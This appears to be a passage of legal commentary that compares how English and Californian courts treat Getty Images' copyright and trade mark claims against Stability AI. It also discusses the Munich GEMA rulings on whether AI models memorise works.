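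Getty has a similar difficulty with the injunction. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a plaintiff has had to show that money would not be an adequate remedy. Stability can argue that it would be adequate here because Getty already sells licences for AI training. Getty's better answer is that it chooses its customers and sets conditions to protect photographers, and that a later payment would not give it that control.

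The possibility of an order to destroy the models would probably help Getty most in settlement talks, because Stability would have to take the risk seriously even if Thompson seemed unlikely to grant the order. Such an order could make Stability delete its own copies and stop offering the models, but it would not remove Stable Diffusion from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

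## The same facts under English and US law

Suppose a Getty staff photographer took a picture of a ferry in fog off Seattle in 2016. Getty put it on its website with a caption and its usual watermark, and registered the US copyright the same month. LAION's list included a link to it. In autumn 2022 Stability followed the link, downloaded the picture to a server in the United States and used it to train version 2.1 of Stable Diffusion. Getty alleges that Stability did this with millions of real pictures.

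### One photograph, step by step

Only the Californian court has to decide whether the download was lawful, because Getty dropped its training claim in London. In California, Getty must prove that it owns and registered the picture and that Stability made the copy. If it does, Stability must prove that the copying was fair use. The download could still matter indirectly in England through section 27 of the CDPA.

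During training, the software copies the ferry image into the memory of the graphics chips, briefly each time. Under the CDPA, even a transient copy counts. The US Copyright Act requires a copy to last for "more than transitory duration", which is presumably why Getty Images says in its complaint that Stability's copies were "neither transitory nor ephemeral". This difference matters little for the ferry image, because the file on the server lasted long enough under either law.

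By the end of training, the ferry photograph has slightly changed some of the model's weights, as have millions of other pictures, and nobody can recover the photograph from them. The Court of Appeal has to decide whether weights made this way can be an infringing copy of the photograph. Getty must persuade the judges about the meaning of the Act, but neither side has to prove anything more about the photograph. In California, none of Getty's seven counts is about the weights alone. The weights matter mainly for the remedy, since Getty wants the court to order their destruction.

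Then someone in London downloads version 2.1 from Hugging Face. The High Court has already found that downloads like this are imports and that Stability distributed the model in the course of business, so if Getty wins its appeal, it will have little left to prove on this step. Thompson can't award damages for the London download under US copyright law, and Getty's claim covers only infringement in the United States.

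Finally, one user in London and another in San Francisco ask the model for a "news photo" of a ferry. Each gets a picture of an invented ferry with a smeared Getty Images watermark across it. If neither picture resembles Getty's photograph, the dispute is about trade marks. Getty has already won on this version of the facts in London, but in San Francisco it still has to prove to a jury that people are likely to be confused and, for the dilution claims, that its name is famous. It also has newer evidence there, a December 2024 article on the website Photutorial that found it "very easy" to reproduce the Getty watermark with Stable Diffusion.

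If the San Francisco picture closely resembles Getty's photograph, Getty could also claim copyright infringement, a kind of claim it dropped in London.

| Step | England | California |
|---|---|---|
| Stability downloads the photograph to a US server | No court is deciding this | Getty must prove ownership, registration and copying; Stability must prove fair use |
| Training software copies it into memory | No court is deciding this | The same, but very brief copies may not count |
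| The weights keep its influence but no copy of it | The Court of Appeal must decide whether they can be an infringing copy | Relevant mainly to whether the court should order their destruction |
| Someone downloads the weights in London | Depends on the answer to the previous step; the High Court has already found the main facts | Outside the claim |
| A user in London gets a watermarked picture | The High Court found trade mark infringement; damages remain | Outside the claim |
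| A user in San Francisco gets a watermarked picture | Outside the claim | Getty must prove likely confusion and, for dilution, fame |

### The meaning of a phrase and the effect on a market

The Court of Appeal has to interpret the term "infringing copy", and the parties agree on the relevant facts. The interpretation doesn't depend on Getty's lost sales, Stability's reasons for building the model, or whether customers use it to make fantasy art or to replace stock photographs. The answer will be the same for the ferry photograph as for every other photograph that Stability copied abroad and that left no copy in the weights.

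Thompson has to consider all of those things. Fair use depends on what the copying was for and what it did to the market, so two developers could copy the same photograph in the same way and get different results. A company that trains a model to detect damaged ferries would have a much stronger fair use defense than one that trains a model to generate pictures of ferries and sells them to travel magazines. The American case therefore needs much more evidence about Getty's business than the English appeal does.

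English law has no defence as broad as fair use. Its fair dealing exceptions each cover a purpose listed in the CDPA, such as non-commercial research, criticism, quotation or parody. A defendant whose purpose isn't on the list can't rely on them, however reasonable the use. The exception for reporting current events doesn't cover photographs. If Stability had trained the model in England, arguing that the result was transformative would have helped it little unless the training fell within one of these categories or another exception, such as the one for temporary copies.

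The two courts could therefore reach results that look inconsistent without either making a mistake. If Thompson holds that copying the ferry was fair use and the Court of Appeal adopts Getty's reading of section 27, the copying would be lawful in the country where it happened, but the weights could be an infringing copy as soon as someone downloaded them in London. The English court would have to imagine the training taking place in the UK, where Stability would have no fair use defence. If Thompson instead rejects fair use and the Court of Appeal rejects Getty's reading, Stability would owe damages in California for copying the ferry but could still distribute the resulting model in London.

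### Whether weights can contain a photograph

All of this assumes that nobody can recover the ferry photograph from the model. If the picture had gone viral and LAION's list had linked to 400 copies of it on different websites, the model might have memorised it, and a user who typed in the caption might get something very close to the original. It would then be natural to say that the weights contained the photograph, even though no one could identify which numbers stored it.

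No English court has decided whether that is right because, according to the High Court, Getty accepted at trial that the weights did not store its photographs. If the weights did store the ferry photograph, Getty could argue that they contained a copy and so met Joanna Smith's test.

In its California complaint, Getty alleges "upon information and belief" that Stability's models are prone to training too long on the same or similar pictures, leading to "memorization of certain individual training images". Getty uses this allegation to explain why some generated pictures resemble its own. It doesn't name any Getty photograph that it says the weights contain.

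The two positions don't currently conflict, because a model can have memorised a few of its training pictures even if there is no evidence that any of them were Getty's. They would come much closer to conflicting if Getty told an American jury that the weights contained one of the 25,647 photographs on its list. Stability would certainly quote Getty's English concession, which covered the millions of works in the English claim, probably including many on that list.

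Stability might also argue that judicial estoppel bars Getty from changing its position. American courts usually apply that doctrine only if the party persuaded the first court to accept its earlier position and would gain an unfair advantage by switching. Getty lost in London, partly because of what it had conceded, so it is hard to see what advantage it got. The American complaint also covers versions of Stable Diffusion that were not part of the English trial, including 1.5, 3.0 and 3.5, and Getty has conceded nothing about those.

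The US Copyright Act might suit an argument about memorisation fairly well. It defines copies as objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". A disk holding the weights of a model that can regenerate the ferry arguably fits that definition. In August 2024 Judge Orrick let the artists suing Stability pursue a similar theory, and held that it could proceed at that stage even if the model contained their works only as mathematical representations. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the artists still have to prove that the model contains their works.

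### What the Munich court found

The Munich Regional Court has twice held that a model did contain copyright works. GEMA, the German music rights society, brought both cases.

The first, decided on 11 November 2025, was against OpenAI and concerned the lyrics of nine songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on them, according to Conventus Law's *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court*. The evidence of memorisation came from simple prompts that asked the chatbot for the words or the refrain of a named song. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the answers repeated large parts of the lyrics word for word, and that the court thought the texts too long and complex for this to be a coincidence.

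OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and only reflect patterns learned from the training data as a whole. The court thought it made no difference whether this was right, because the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model", even if only as probabilities, and a user could make them readable again with a computer. It therefore held that both the model itself and the chatbot's answers reproduced the lyrics. The German exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because it covers extracting information from a work but not keeping the whole work.

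The second case, decided on 31 July 2026, was against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. GEMA relied on six well-known works, including "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Its staff and lawyers gave Suno's generator a title, the original lyrics and a musical style, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. They repeated each prompt until the generator produced something close to the original. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026) reports 176 attempts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for "Big in Japan", and between 4 and 14 for the others.

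The judges compared the music themselves and refused Suno's request for an expert. They concluded that the model had memorised the songs, and likened the way it held them to MP3 and JPEG files, which also throw away detail. Suno kept the model on servers in Germany, so the court found a reproduction there.

The 176 attempts are the weakest part of the evidence. GEMA had also supplied the original words, which reveal much about a song's rhythm, so the prompts were not quite as open as the court suggested. But a generator is unlikely to produce a long and recognisable melody by chance, and the finding seems fairly safe for the songs that took only a few attempts. GEMA lost one of its claims because of the number of attempts. German law gives owners a separate right over making a work available at a time the user chooses, and the court held that a user who might need 176 attempts doesn't have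 that choice.

The Munich judges also ruled on Suno's training in the United States. They applied American law, rejected fair use and ordered Suno to stop copying the songs there for training. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) explains that the court based its jurisdiction on a German statute about collecting societies that does not help other copyright owners. Getty therefore could not have relied on that statute to bring its American training claim in Munich.

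### Why Munich and London do not contradict each other

Commentators disagree about how much the German and English courts differ. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* says the OpenAI ruling directly contradicts the English one. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* says the courts understand the technology in fundamentally different ways. Taylor Wessing think the courts took comparable approaches but reached different results because the evidence differed.

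Taylor Wessing's reading is better. GEMA showed the Munich court that the models had output long passages of particular songs. Getty gave Joanna Smith no similar evidence for any photograph in the case and did not ask her to find that the model had memorised one. She accepted expert evidence that such models can memorise pictures. The Munich judges said in the Suno case that "Not all models memorize their training data."

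Even with GEMA's victories to draw on, a Munich judge who received Getty's evidence about the foggy ferry would not have ruled that the weights contained the picture. Joanna Smith would have had to decide a question she never reached if she had received evidence like GEMA's, though she might still have disagreed with Munich. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* objects to calling memorisation "storage", and an English judge could likewise hold that a model can regenerate a picture without storing it. The comparison with compressed files makes that harder to argue, because everyone accepts that a JPEG is a copy even though it doesn't contain the original pixels either.

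Neither German ruling is final. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, as GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* confirms, and Suno could appeal too. The EU's highest court is also considering a claim by a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, over Google's Gemini. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to that court has suggested Google could be liable for responses that infringe copyright.

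The Suno ruling may also help Getty less in California than it seems. Thompson does not have to follow a German court's view of American law, and she has American rulings to work from. The Munich judges distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because Suno's model produced recognisable copies of the songs, while the models in those cases had not been shown to do that with the authors' books. The ferry photograph is closer to the books in this respect. Unless Getty can show generated pictures that closely match its photographs, Stability can cite the German reasoning in its favour.

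### What each case can do to the other

Neither the Court of Appeal's decision nor Thompson's will bind courts in the other country. Judges sometimes find foreign rulings persuasive. Joanna Smith drew support from a 2022 EU ruling, which she did not have to follow, that saving a work in cloud storage counts as reproducing it. But these two courts can take little from each other's decisions, because the Court of Appeal is interpreting wording that isn't in the American statute and Thompson is applying a defence that isn't in the English one.

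Evidence is more likely to carry over. The English judgment quotes several of Stability's internal messages, and Getty can probably use them in California because they are now public. In February 2023, Stability staff discussing how to remove watermarks from the training set referred to watermarked images as "half the data". The next month, an employee reported getting "watermarks and furniture" 20% of the time. In April 2024, Richard Vencu, the infrastructure specialist whom Stability chose not to call at trial, wrote that web addresses with "getty" in the domain "are clearly coming from a getty website". That message could be quite damaging to any claim that Stability had no practical way to exclude Getty's own website. It would help Getty less with pictures that Stability took from the websites of Getty's customers.

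The account Stability gave in England of how and where the training took place is also useful to Getty. Stability's agreement about the 17 named works is less useful, because Stability limited it to the English proceedings.

Stability can use the English case against Getty too, and the ruling on licences may help it most. Joanna Smith applied New York law and held that only half of Getty's sample agreements with photographers were exclusive. If any of the 25,647 photographs depend on similar agreements, Stability will have a reasoned judgment to show Thompson. It probably can't argue that the judgment settles the matter. American courts can treat an issue as closed when the same parties have already litigated it abroad, but usually only if the earlier result depended on it, and Getty's English claim failed for another reason.

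Evidence from California would probably come too late for the present appeal, since the Court of Appeal rarely accepts new evidence. It could still matter if Getty wins and the High Court has to work out damages, or it could support a new claim. If documents Stability produced in the American case showed that version 3.5 had memorised a Getty photograph, and the American court allowed Getty to use them in England, Getty might be able to sue there over that version, which was not part of the English trial.

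The cases may affect each other most through settlement. Both are about the same models, and Stability would have little reason to settle in one country while Getty kept suing it in the other. The English decision will probably arrive before 12 March 2027, the deadline for requesting summary judgment in the California case. A win for Getty would expose Stability to damages for years of UK downloads and should raise the price of a settlement. If Getty lost, it would have higher legal costs and would have to rely on the California case.

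The effect on the price may be modest, though, because Stability could limit its future liability in the UK by ending downloads there, but it has no similarly easy remedy if it loses on fair use. Even a clear victory in England would not help either side predict how Thompson will rule on fair use.
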